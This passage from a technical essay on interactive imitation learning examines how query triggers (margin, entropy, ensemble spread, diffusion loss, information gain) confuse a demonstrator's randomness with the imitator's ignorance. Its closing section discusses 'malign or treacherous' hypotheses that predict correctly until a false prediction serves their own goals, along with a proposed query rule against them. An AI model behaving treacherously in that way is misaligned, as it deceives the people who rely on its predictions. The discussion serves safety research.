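for whichever value of ε makes this smallest. T(ε) is the number of visits to situations where the demonstrator's margin is ε or less. R measures how hard it is to learn the demonstrator's model from a stream of answers. E, the *eluder dimension*, is roughly the number of situations the imitator can meet in a row without the earlier answers settling the next one. If every pillar has a 95 to 5 split, one can choose ε = 0.8, and T(ε) is zero. The bound then hardly grows with the number of visits. If every pillar is a coin-flip, T(ε) counts every visit for every ε, and the bound allows a query each time.

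Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any method that reliably makes few mistakes, whatever its trigger, must on some problems ask a number of queries that grows in proportion to 1/m². *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a similar square in general results on random demonstrators, where the data needed for an error of ε grow with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for deterministic demonstrators.

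Asking repeatedly at near-ties is wasteful because a wrong choice there does the least harm. If a walker goes left 51% of the time, an imitator that always goes right will agree with her on 49% of walks instead of 51%, and avoiding this loss would take thousands of answers. The paper's bound on mistakes reflects this by multiplying T(ε) by ε, while its bound on queries includes each of those visits in full. A designer could therefore add a condition that stops the queries once Δ falls below, say, 0.1. If the forecast's margin is also below 0.1 at that point, the true margin is at most 0.2, which limits the loss from choosing the wrong side. The same condition would suit an imitator designed to match the walker's probabilities, because Δ measures the uncertainty in its estimate of them, whether or not she favours one side.

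### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, the imitator may reach situations that the demonstrator would never enter and would not know how to handle. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who is sure of the right action in familiar traffic but perhaps not in an emergency. Their guarantee counts only the small-margin situations that the demonstrator's best-action policy would itself pass through, multiplied by the number of steps in the task. This makes it stronger than a guarantee that also counted situations only the imitator reaches. For example, a tie in a side corridor that the demonstrator never enters is not counted, but a tie at a pillar in the middle of her usual route is.

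The paper also gives a reason to accept the burden of querying the demonstrator. For some tasks, if an imitator learns only from recordings of a noisy demonstrator, the number of recordings it needs doubles with each added step, reaching the order of a million for twenty steps. This happens even though she clearly favours one action at every step along the right path. An imitator that can query her along the way avoids this growth.

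Sekhari and colleagues tried their method on Cart Pole, a standard simulated problem in which the learner balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their method learned more slowly per round than DAgger, which asks for the demonstrator's action at every step the learner takes and retrains on the answers, but it reached the same performance with far fewer queries. Some versions had several simulated experts, each of whom acted well only when the cart was in a certain range of positions and pushed at random elsewhere. The learner followed whichever expert it judged had the strongest preference for one action, and did better than a learner that queried the same experts at every step. In these tests, an expert pushed at random only where it didn't know the right push and another expert did. None of the tests had a demonstrator choosing at random between two equally good actions.

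### Different words, same meaning

Ties are common in text because people can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose the woman at the travel agency always wants local specialities for one client, and she phrases the request in eight different ways, each equally often. An imitator that has learned this has a predictive distribution with an entropy of ln 8, or 2.079 nats. For another client, the imitator has learned the one sentence she would use to request local specialities and the one she would use to request a starred restaurant, but not which she wants, so it gives each sentence equal probability. Its entropy is only 0.693 nats. An entropy trigger with a threshold between the two values would ask about the first client, where there is nothing useful to learn, but not about the second. A margin trigger can't distinguish the two cases, since the most likely message is tied with another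 in both.

The remedy is to group messages by meaning and measure the uncertainty over the groups. The wording of a message fixes its meaning, so the total splits exactly:

**entropy of the wording = entropy of the meaning + average entropy of the wording once the meaning is known**

For the first client, the entropy of the meaning is 0 and the margin between meanings is 1, so neither trigger fires. For the second, the entropy stays at 0.693 and the margin at 0, so both can fire. If the imitator were undecided between the two meanings and had eight equally likely wordings for each, its total entropy would be 2.773, of which only 0.693 would come from uncertainty about what to book.

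An imitator can't list every message it might send, so it estimates the entropy of the meaning from a sample of, for example, ten candidate messages. A language model checks each pair and puts two messages in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the distribution of messages across groups is the *semantic entropy*. If all ten messages are worded differently but nine mean the same thing, grouping lowers the entropy from 2.303 to 0.325. The weighting that Li and colleagues applied to screen clicks is similar in that it discounts differences that rarely change the effect.

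Grouping messages by meaning removes only the uncertainty about wording. If the woman asks for local specialities on half the nights and a starred restaurant on the others, the entropy of the meaning stays at 0.693 however well the imitator knows her, and a fixed threshold below that value again produces endless queries. An option class would stop the queries because it merges any actions she mixes in the same situation, not just messages that would have the same effect.

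Some of the uncertainty that grouping removes is real ignorance. A new imitator may not know which of the eight phrasings she prefers, and more queries would teach it, so even a trigger based purely on epistemic uncertainty could take up her time with them. Grouping prevents this, but the imitator may then get her phrasing wrong without ever asking about it. This is usually harmless, but not if the grouping is too coarse. If the imitator treats "a table by the window" and "a table by the window if possible" as the same request, it may never learn that the booking team turns down a restaurant for failing to meet the first but not the second.

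## Policy models with one peak, and ensembles that compare sampled actions

So far the imitator has picked from a short list of actions. But many robots need a number, such as a steering angle or a gripper position, and a model that outputs numbers can average the ones in its demonstrations. Suppose a robot learns to pass the pillar by copying the walker, and its policy outputs one steering value, where −1 means pass on the left, +1 means pass on the right and 0 means go straight on. The walker steers −1 and +1 with equal probability and never steers 0.

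The simplest way to train such a policy is to have a neural network output a single value, and to adjust the network until the average squared difference from her actions is as small as possible. If the network outputs x at the pillar, the average squared error is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

This is smallest at x = 0. Steering left every time would score 2, because it would be right on half the walks and off by 2 on the other half. Training therefore favours going straight, which she never does, and the robot hits the pillar. More data don't help, because they only make the estimate of her average action more precise. The option classes of the previous section avoid this problem because a classifier chooses among labels and never averages them.

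### Three triggers at the pillar

A trigger could still save the robot by calling the demonstrator in time. Triggers commonly put a threshold on the distance between the robot's action and the demonstrator's, the variance of a Gaussian fitted to her actions, or the disagreement among several models that each minimise squared error. The table shows the typical value of each at the pillar.

| Walks seen | Average distance from her action | Variance of the fitted Gaussian | Spread among squared-error models |
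|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of, say, 0.3, the distance trigger fires on every visit indefinitely. A better policy would not help. A robot that had learned to steer −1 and +1 equally often would match her on half the walks and be off by 2 on the others, for an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for the policy that steers into the pillar.

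The Gaussian trigger also never stops firing, for the reason the section on entropy gave for predictive variance. Its single peak is at 0, so it gives a probability of about 38% to steering values between −0.5 and 0.5, all of which the demonstrator avoids.

The spread among the squared-error models shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of walks, so this trigger stops firing after about a dozen walks. The models agree because each has estimated the average of her actions well, and there is little left to learn about it. But the average is not her policy, and the robot now steers into the pillar without asking for help.

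*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) combines two of these triggers. It lets the imitator act only if its action is close enough to the expert's and the variance across an ensemble of networks is low enough. Menda and colleagues call the second condition the doubt rule. They reason that experts stay away from danger, so a situation unlike anything in the expert's data is probably closer to danger, and the imitator should have less freedom there.

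Menda and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a fixed control law keeps upright, using ten networks trained to minimise squared error. They tuned the doubt rule and the distance rule so that each let the imitator act in the same number of states. Under the doubt rule, the imitator acted in states near the training data, while under the distance rule it also acted in states where it happened to agree with the expert. Averaging did no harm here, because the control law always outputs the same action in the same state. They state that they assume an expert who is "primarily unimodal".

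This assumption fails at the pillar, leaving the designer with two bad options. With the distance rule on, the robot never hits the pillar, but the demonstrator has to steer past it every time. With the doubt rule alone, she can stop steering after about a dozen walks, but the robot hits the pillar. The distance rule also can be applied only after she has given her action, so by itself it saves her no work. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, avoids this problem by training another network to predict when the distance would be too large. At the pillar, that network would correctly predict that the distance is always too large.

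### Handing back control

Once a robot has called the demonstrator, it needs a rule for taking over again, and designers often base this rule on distance too. The method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* leaves her in control until the squared distance between the robot's proposed action and hers is at most ε. After a short warm-up, it sets ε to the average squared distance over all the data she has provided. Its policy minimises squared error, so at the pillar it proposes 0.

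Suppose a tenth of her data come from pillars and the policy matches her everywhere else. Then ε is 0.1, but the squared distance at a pillar is 1 on every visit. So she steers all the way around the pillar, and the robot takes over only in the empty corridor beyond it, no matter how many times they have done this before.

If all her data come from pillars, the rule's decision depends on which way she happens to go. Suppose she went right on 55 of 100 walks, so the policy proposes 0.1 and ε is 0.99. When she goes right, the squared distance is 0.81 and the robot takes over, but when she goes left, it is 1.21 and she has to carry on, although neither choice is evidence of how well the robot imitates her.

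The same distance test also affects the score used to decide when to call her. The robot trains this score towards −1 for actions she took, and towards +1 for its own proposals that lie further than ε from hers. A proposal of 0 at the pillar is always trained towards +1, so the score there stays near its maximum. Even with a perfect imitator, the score at the pillar would stay well above −1. Half of her actions there are "right", which trains the score for "right" towards −1, but in a quarter of all pairings the robot proposes "right" when she went "left", which trains it towards +1. The best fit to these targets is −⅓ (ignoring an additional training term that passes scores back from later steps), whereas the score reaches −1 in a corridor the robot has mastered. Pillars would therefore remain among the highest-scoring situations, and the method calls the demonstrator when the score is in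 the top 5%.

In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert help, the method's policy succeeded on 82% of test runs, compared with 60% for Ensemble-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger, which adds an ensemble's disagreement to its risk test. In a grid world where the learner has to open doors to reach a goal, it succeeded on 63% with about 400 expert steps, compared with 38% and 42% for the other two with 2,000. But the experts were trained neural networks, and the researchers assume that the expert always behaves correctly. A distance test is reasonable for an expert who nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, and none of the experiments used an expert who chose at random between two good actions.

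### Several peaks in one model

The obvious fix is a model that can have more than one peak, such as a *mixture density network*, which outputs several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. At the pillar it can learn two narrow curves, centred on −1 and +1, with a weight of ½ each. A robot that picks one and follows it will pass safely.

*Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compared a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves with simpler networks in a driving simulation built from recordings of a Californian highway. The network that minimised squared error crashed or left the road on 28% of runs, one with a single bell curve on 15%, and one with a mixture of ten on 8%. The demonstrations came from a program rather than people, but this ordering is what one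 would expect if averaging several good manoeuvres produces bad ones.

The same network also gives a measure of uncertainty. Its total variance splits into two parts:

**total variance = average variance within the peaks + variance between the peaks' centres**

If each peak at the pillar has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance within the peaks is 0.01 and the variance between them is 1. Choi and colleagues call the variance within the peaks aleatoric and the variance between them epistemic, and their car switches to a cautious rule-based driver when the logarithm of the epistemic variance exceeds −2. At the pillar that logarithm is 0, so the car switches on every visit, however much data the model is trained on.

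The labels conflict with an example from the same paper. Choi and colleagues write that a driver with a car in front and both sides open can reasonably steer either way, and they call this a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. In one of their synthetic tests, the data came from a function and its mirror image, which they compare to the choice between turning left and turning right. The variance between the peaks was high, and the variance within them was low. When they removed the data from a region instead, both variances were high. A trigger that used both variances might have distinguished a choice from missing data, at least in these examples, but theirs uses only one.

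The mistake comes from treating the peaks as rival hypotheses, as "always left" and "always right" were for the undecided imitator. A mixture density network that has learned the demonstrator's habits has two peaks because she goes both ways, so another walk doesn't remove either of them. Unnecessary switching also took up nobody's time in Choi and colleagues' work, because it handed control to a program. With the trigger, the ten-curve network had no collisions in either of two traffic conditions.

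### Five models, one draw each

Most newer robot policies can represent several peaks. A *diffusion policy*, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. Different starting noise leads to different actions, so a well-trained policy at the pillar steers −1 about half the time and +1 about half the time. This fixes the action, but the ensemble trigger can now fire just because the members sampled different sides, even if they all learned the same distribution.

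Suppose five such policies have each learned the walker's habits perfectly, and the trigger samples one action from each and computes the variance of the five. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin five times. All five actions agree one time in 16, which gives a variance of 0. They split four to one five times in 16, which gives 0.8 (dividing by four, the usual correction for five samples), and three to two ten times in 16, which gives 1.2. The average variance is exactly 1. Training on more walks doesn't reduce it, because the trigger compares sampled actions and not the distributions they come from.

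The result would be the same if the five policies had learned almost nothing. Suppose each has learned "always left" or "always right", depending on chance differences in its training data. Their five actions again behave like five coin tosses, with the same probabilities for each split, so the variance of single draws can't separate the two cases. Averaging many draws from each policy would separate them at this pillar, and comparing the policies' whole distributions does so in general, as a later section explains.

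*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) illustrates this failure in a small navigation task with two paths to the goal, one clockwise round a circle and one counter-clockwise. In 100 runs, the spread of an ensemble's actions distinguished states along the paths from states far away from them, but it was misleading at the fork, where the policies disagreed about which way to go despite plentiful training data. The paper adds that many robots now plan a sequence of actions at a time, and two plans that start on different sides move further apart with each step, which can inflate the spread even more.

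### Diff-DAgger

Their remedy uses the quantity that a diffusion policy minimises in training. Training takes an action from the data, adds random noise of a random strength, and adjusts the network until it predicts the added noise, or a closely related target, as accurately as possible. The average squared error of this prediction is the *diffusion loss*. The trigger works as follows:

1. After training, the robot computes the diffusion loss for every situation and action in its data, averaging over 512 random choices of noise for each.
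2. It sets a threshold at a high quantile α of these losses, the 99th percentile in most of the tasks.
3. As it works, it generates a plan for the current situation and computes the diffusion loss of that plan.
4. If the loss is above the threshold K times in a row, with K equal to 1 or 2 depending on the task, the expert takes over and finishes the task.
5. After every few interventions, the robot retrains on the enlarged data and recomputes the threshold.

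At a familiar pillar, a plan to go left resembles many plans in the data, and so does a plan to go right. If the added noise is weak, the network can tell which side a noisy plan came from and remove the noise accurately. The loss can therefore be low for both plans, even though they are far apart.

The error isn't quite as low as it would be for a predictable person. Suppose the noise is as strong as the action itself. For a walker who always goes left, a perfect network can subtract her action and recover the noise exactly, so the error is 0. For the fair-coin walker, a noisy value near 0 could be "left" with noise to the right or "right" with noise to the left. Even a perfect network then has an average squared error of about 0.45, on a scale where always predicting zero noise gives 1. Some of her randomness therefore stays in the score however well the network is trained.

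The threshold usually makes up for this because it comes from data that include her walks past pillars. But it depends on how common those walks are, as the percentile thresholds for entropy do. If visits to pillars have the highest losses and make up 10% of the data, about one in ten exceeds the 99th percentile, but if they make up less than 1%, nearly all do. Requiring two violations in a row helps if the scores on successive steps vary independently, but not if the loss stays high throughout the approach to the pillar.

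Diffusion loss is best understood as a measure of how much a situation and a plan resemble the training data. A high loss often indicates that the model lacks knowledge, since a network tends to predict noise badly on inputs unlike its training data. But like the coverage test in the previous section, the loss can't show that one walk is too few. A robot that has seen a single walk to the left can fit it closely, and its plan to go left can then have a low loss.

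Lee and colleagues tested whether the trigger predicts failure. They trained policies that succeeded about half the time on simulated robot tasks, ran each for 100 episodes without help, and checked whether the trigger had fired in the episodes that failed. They compared the trigger with ThriftyDAgger and with Ensemble-DAgger using five diffusion policies. The table gives the F1 score and then the accuracy.

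| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Pushing a block, one expert | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.14 / 0.37 | 0.22 / 0.21 |
| Plain average | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

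The paper's summaries of these results don't agree. The abstract and introduction give an improvement of 39.0%, which the introduction says is in F1 score over the baselines. The body gives improvements of 42.7% in F1 and 38.4% in accuracy over Ensemble-DAgger, and of 22.6% and 32.8% over ThriftyDAgger. The plain averages in the table match none of these, whether the improvement is measured in points or as a relative increase. The figures for the plugging task are also inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of the rates at which a trigger is right about failures and about successes, so it has to lie between them. For Ensemble-DAgger the two rates are 0.22 and 0.27, yet the accuracy is 0.37, and the figures for ThriftyDAgger have the same problem. Without this task, Diff-DAgger's average F1 score is 0.83, against 0.57 and 0.58 for the baselines, so its advantage is still large.

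The pushing task is the closest to the pillar example. One expert learned to turn the block clockwise and the other counter-clockwise, and they took turns giving demonstrations. The ensemble triggered a request for help in only 29% of the episodes that failed, though one would expect constant requests. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which also comes from the training data. Disagreement within the ensemble is high wherever the experts' plans diverge, and this raises the threshold so far that unfamiliar situations no longer exceed it. The entropy trigger failed the same way in the pillar example, when ten pillars among 100 recorded situations raised the 95th percentile to the entropy of a coin flip.

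The two ways of turning the block can't fully explain why the ensemble was a poor trigger for requesting help. When the demonstrations came only from the counter-clockwise expert, it still triggered requests in 89% of successful episodes. Diff-DAgger triggered them in 8% of successful episodes with one expert and 48% with two. This increase may be partly because variation between the experts affected the loss, or it may be due only to the lower threshold Lee and colleagues used for the two-expert version (the 90th percentile instead of the 99th).

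After several rounds of learning from images with two experts, the Diff-DAgger policy succeeded on 79% of episodes and the Ensemble-DAgger policy on 59%, below the 71% of a policy that learned only from recordings. Diff-DAgger also uses one network instead of five, and each round on the pushing task took about an eighth as long as with Ensemble-DAgger.

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) compared several triggers on four simulated kitchen and household tasks, using 150 test runs of a diffusion policy for each. Its own trigger uses a separate model to estimate task progress from camera images, and calls for help when progress drops sharply or stalls. At its best setting, this trigger's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs) was at least 0.96 on every task, and none of the others, including Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, performed as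 well across all four. UCF, another of the triggers, adds the divergence between a diffusion policy's modes to the variance within them, so it should count the pillar as uncertain, as the mixture density trigger does. A progress trigger avoids this problem because passing on either side counts as progress. But it only detects that something is going wrong, so a robot that always passed on the left would never set it off, even if the robot still had something to learn.

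### The entropy of sampled plans

Another approach also samples actions but measures their entropy instead of their variance. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, which samples a batch of plans for the current situation. For each future time step, it divides the range of possible actions into bins, counts how many samples fall into each bin and computes the entropy of the counts. The sum of these entropies over all steps is the *action-chunk entropy*, where a chunk is a short sequence of planned actions.

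The pillar example shows the advantage of entropy over variance. With the steering range from −1 to +1 divided into ten equal bins, samples split evenly between −1 and +1 have a variance of 1 and an entropy of 0.693. Samples spread evenly over the whole range have a variance of only 0.33, but an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303. Entropy therefore ranks the clean choice between two actions as less uncertain than the even spread, while variance ranks it as more uncertain.

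This still measures total uncertainty, so it can't separate the walker's variety from the robot's ignorance if both produce the same samples. It works best if ignorance makes the samples scatter and skill makes them cluster, and whether they do is an empirical question. An expert who passes the pillar at a different distance each time would also make the samples scatter.

Computing the entropy of whole plans would require an impractically large number of samples, so FIPER computes it separately for each step and adds the results, which causes a further distortion. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the two routes occupy different bins at every step. The walker's single choice has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the sum counts it 16 times and comes to 11.1. A robot that scattered its samples evenly over all ten bins for four steps, and was certain about the rest, would score only 9.2.

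FIPER reduces this problem by raising an alarm only if the situation is also unfamiliar. It measures familiarity by training one network on observations from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The outputs match on similar observations and differ on new ones. Both this difference and the entropy have to exceed thresholds set from successful runs, so high entropy at a familiar pillar doesn't cause an alarm by itself.

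The FIPER paper tests this on five tasks, two on real robots. With one kind of threshold, requiring both signals caught 91% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 35% of the successful runs, while accepting either signal caught all the failures but raised a false alarm on 95% of the successful runs. The average balanced accuracy was 0.78 for the combination, 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for unfamiliarity alone. In the block-stacking task, which allows six arrangements, entropy alone reached 0.73 and the combination did no better. A competing score, which measures how much successive plans differ, reached 0.66 on that task, and the FIPER paper attributes its weakness to the moments when a policy settles on one of several options.

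These results support using the combined alarm to predict failure. They don't show that it is a good way to choose what a robot should ask about, because a pillar can become familiar long before the robot can estimate how often the walker goes left.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) separates a robot's choice between strategies from its uncertainty within one. The method sets how many steps of a plan the robot carries out before making a new one. Earlier work based this number on the entropy of 20 sampled plans. But when the task was to put two pots on a stove, the samples could start with different pots, which raised the entropy even if each plan was precise. The new method instead follows one plan to a late stage of its generation and estimates how much the final actions could still vary from there.

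At the pillar, a plan that is 90% formed is already near −1 or +1, so hardly any variation remains. Almost all the variance is between the two sides, and the method doesn't count it. In 100 runs of the two-pot task, the robot replanned 15% fewer times than with the entropy method and succeeded just as often, in 75% of runs.

The split is nearly the same as that of Choi and colleagues, but they trigger on the variance between the peaks, while Ben-Ami and colleagues leave it out. Leaving it out is sensible for choosing when to make a new plan, but neither method is right for choosing when to query a person. Suppose a network has learned from a crowd in which half the people always go left and half always go right, and it now has to imitate one new person from that crowd. Its output has two sharp peaks with a variance of 1 between them, and a single query would show which kind of person she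 is. The output is the same for the fair-coin walker, whom the network has watched a thousand times, but there a query would show nothing. The first method would query in both cases, and the second, used as a trigger, would query in neither.

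## Hypotheses that treat the human as deterministic

Expected information gain can separate chance from ignorance only if some of the imitator's hypotheses allow for chance. Under a *deterministic hypothesis*, the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, so the entropy of her next action is 0. If the imitator has no other kind of hypothesis, the average entropy of its hypotheses is also 0, and the identity from the first section shrinks to

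**entropy of the predictive distribution = expected information gain**

When an imitator's hypotheses all treat the human as deterministic, all its uncertainty counts as epistemic, however randomly the human acts. Designers still have a good reason to use such hypotheses, because the imitator learns very fast when the human really is predictable.

### Learning by elimination

Suppose a pillar can stand in any of 1,023 numbered places across a wide hall. The walker passes it on the left if the place's number is at or below a fixed cut-off, and on the right otherwise. The imitator gives equal weight to 1,024 hypotheses about the cut-off, from 0 ("always right") to 1,023 ("always left").

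One wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic hypothesis for good. If the imitator can choose where to ask, it should ask about place 512 first, because half of the 1,024 hypotheses predict "left" there. Either answer eliminates 512 of them, the next query eliminates 256, and after 10 queries only one is left. Each query yields ln 2 nats, for a total of ln 1,024.

Usually the imitator can't choose where the pillar is. *Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple rule for this case, credited to earlier work by Cohn and others. The imitator asks only when hypotheses that fit all the earlier answers disagree about the present case. If the pillar is equally likely to be anywhere on each visit, the imitator finds the cut-off after about 13 queries on average. This takes about 1,500 visits, but on nearly all of them the remaining hypotheses agree, so the imitator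 acts without asking and is always right.

Elimination is much slower when the hypotheses split unevenly. Michael Cohen presented his and his colleagues' imitator in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which a query typically removes only one hypothesis, even though the human is deterministic.

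Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, every wrong hypothesis predicts the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees and the rest predict the right action. So on every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, it is correct, so the imitator has to ask the human every time.

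With 1,024 hypotheses, eliminating the wrong ones can take 1,023 queries instead of 10. In Christiano's case, the number of queries grows with the number of hypotheses, rather than with its logarithm as it would if each query eliminated a constant fraction of them. The imitator can finish sooner if the special decision comes early, because the answer there eliminates all the remaining wrong hypotheses at once. The first query has an expected information gain of only about 0.008 nats, so an information-gain trigger with a threshold of 0.01 would never fire, and the imitator would follow the majority into the catastrophe.

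### Guarantees that need a predictable demonstrator

Some of the best-known theorems about imitation also depend on a nearly deterministic demonstrator, although this is not always obvious from their assumptions. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) study a learner that trains a classifier on recordings to predict the demonstrator's action at each step. They explicitly don't assume that she is deterministic, but they do assume that the learner ends up with a single action for each situation and step, and that this action differs from hers at most a fraction ε of the time.

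ε can be small only if the demonstrator rarely varies her actions. If ε is 1%, the first lemma of Cohen and colleagues implies that in at least 90% of the situations she meets at any given step, she takes the learner's action at least 90% of the time. They therefore describe the assumption as only slightly weaker than determinism.

The main theorem guarantees that, over a task of H steps with a reward of at most R per step, the learner's expected total reward is at most 2√ε × H²R below the demonstrator's. If she chooses by coin toss at every step, ε can't be less than ½, and the bound is at least 1.41 × H²R. The theorem then guarantees nothing, since no policy can earn more than HR.

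Syed and Schapire use a coin-flipping demonstrator to explain why good demonstrators are easier to learn from. Suppose she acts optimally and picks at random between two actions in every situation. A classifier will mispredict her action half the time, but both actions must be optimal, or her policy would not be. A learner that always picks the same one therefore does as well as she does. Syed and Schapire also prove a second bound that shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε when the demonstrator is close to optimal.

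The argument is sound for a learner that only has to earn as much reward as the demonstrator, but it doesn't help an imitator that should match the probabilities of her actions.

Judah and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator is deterministic. Their learner runs its current policy in a simulator and asks her what to do in selected situations. In favourable cases, the number of queries grows as T log(T³/ε), where T is the number of steps and ε is now the acceptable shortfall in total reward. With complete recordings, the number of labelled actions needed grows as T³/ε. For ten steps and a shortfall of 0.1, these formulas give about 92 queries and 10,000 labelled actions, ignoring constant factors.

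The favourable cases resemble the hall with 1,023 places, where the range of places the imitator is unsure about keeps shrinking. The gain depends on each answer ruling something out for good. If the walker's answers are random, the imitator can still rule out hypotheses, but the answers no longer justify doing so.

### A coin-flipper who doesn't fit

Now suppose that the walker tosses a fair coin at every pillar, and the imitator has only the hypotheses "always left" and "always right". She goes left, which eliminates "always right". If she later goes right at the same pillar, that eliminates "always left" too. Every weight is then zero, so the weights can't be rescaled to add up to one and the imitator has no prediction. Two choices at the same pillar conflict half the time, and five choices include a conflict 15 times in 16. Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that randomness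 makes "single-elimination-style learning" impossible.

A complete breakdown at least shows that something is wrong with the hypotheses. An imitator that asks only when its surviving hypotheses disagree never reaches that point. After one answer at the pillar, only one hypothesis is left, so the imitator never asks again and treats one random choice as the demonstrator's fixed habit.

The same happens in the hall. The imitator queries her only where some of the remaining cut-offs predict "left" and others "right", so at least one cut-off remains whichever way she goes. It settles on a single cut-off after seven or eight queries on average, although she doesn't have one. With a predictable walker, it takes about 13. The imitator can detect that no cut-off fits her only if it gets answers at places where it would not have queried her, for instance because she corrects it or because it starts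 from recordings of her walks.

### Allowing for mistakes

The usual fix is to let every hypothesis be wrong some of the time. Suppose the imitator gives equal weight to two hypotheses, "mostly left" and "mostly right", and under each the walker takes the less likely side on 10% of her walks. A single walk no longer eliminates either hypothesis. A walk to the left multiplies the odds in favour of "mostly left" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a walk to the right divides them by 9. The odds therefore depend only on the *lead*, the number of walks to one side minus the number to the other.

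| Lead | Odds for the leading side | Weight on it | Expected information gain of the next query (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.368 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.146 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.002 |

Suppose the imitator keeps asking until it is at least 99% sure, which requires a lead of three. If the walker chooses by coin flip, each answer moves the lead up or down by one at random, and it takes 9 queries on average to reach three on either side. The imitator then stops, with odds of 729 to 1 in favour of a side chosen by chance. It will go that way on about 90% of its walks, while she goes each way on half of hers.

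A trigger based on expected information gain would do the same with a threshold of, say, 0.01 nats. The gain is low because the two hypotheses no longer compete, even though both are wrong.

The number of queries is only weak evidence that none of the imitator's hypotheses is right. A walker who goes left 90% of the time takes 3.7 queries on average, but the coin-flipper also finishes in three queries one time in four. The proportions of her answers are stronger evidence. If the imitator stops after nine queries, she has gone one way six times and the other way three times. A fair coin would produce that exact sequence with a probability of 1 in 512. The hypothesis that the imitator is now almost certain of, "mostly left" or "mostly right", would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 1,900, so the data favour the fair coin by nearly four to one. The imitator can't use this evidence,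 because it compares its hypotheses only with each other.

More data make the imitator more confident. If it starts from recordings of 100 walks by someone who chooses by flipping a coin, one option leads by about eight on average, and a lead of eight gives odds of 43 million to 1 in that option's favor. With another 100 recordings, the odds may be just as extreme in favor of the other option.

### One hypothesis for every sequence

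The imitator can also have too many hypotheses rather than too few. Suppose it has one deterministic hypothesis for every possible sequence of the walker's choices, so that it can explain anything she might do without using chance. For 20 walks, that is 2²⁰, or about a million, hypotheses with equal weights. Under one of them, she goes left, left, right, left and so on, and another differs from it only on the last walk.

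Her first answer eliminates half the sequences, since half begin the other way. Among the rest, as many continue with "left" as with "right", so the forecast for the second walk is still ½. Each later answer also eliminates half of the remaining sequences and leaves the next forecast unchanged. Every query therefore yields the maximum information gain of 0.693 nats. If the list of sequences is infinite, an information-gain trigger fires on every visit, just as the entropy trigger did.

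The imitator does learn more and more about which sequence is true, but only by learning what she has already done. In the hall, it could also work out from an answer about one place what she would do in others. Here, an answer doesn't help it predict any later walk.

This imitator makes all the same forecasts as the settled one from the first section, including the joint forecasts that distinguished the settled imitator from the undecided one. Yet the expected information gain is 0 for the settled imitator and 0.693 nats for this one, only because the settled imitator represents the demonstrator's unpredictability within a single hypothesis, while this one spreads it over many.

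Adding "fair coin" to the list doesn't help much. Suppose the imitator gives it half the weight and divides the other half among the sequences. A walk to the left has probability ½ under "fair coin" and also ½ under the sequences taken together, so no answer ever shifts weight between "fair coin" and the sequences. The information gain falls from 0.693 to 0.347 nats and stays there.

A flexible enough model can come close to having such a list without anyone writing it out. If its inputs include the date, the light and the walker's shoes, it can fit some rule to almost any short sequence of lefts and rights. Sometimes such a rule is true, as when she avoids a wet floor, and then further questions are worth asking.

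The walker tosses the same coin in all these examples, but by the imitator's own measure, its ignorance is resolved after one answer, after about nine, or never, depending on its hypotheses. The choice of hypotheses therefore determines what counts as ignorance, and a trigger based on information gain depends on that choice too.

### Kosoy's query rule

For a human who really is deterministic, the forum discussion produced a precise answer to the question of how many queries an imitator needs. Christiano's bad case was meant as a warning about a particular kind of hypothesis. A hypothesis can be a program with goals of its own, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until a false prediction would serve those goals. The participants call such hypotheses malign or treacherous. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher,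 sketched a rule for dealing with them. She simplified the problem to two actions, 0 and 1, and made these assumptions:

- All hypotheses are deterministic.
- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the imitator can discard any hypothesis with less.
- The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε.
- Predictions based only on hypotheses that aren't malign are safe, and so is querying.

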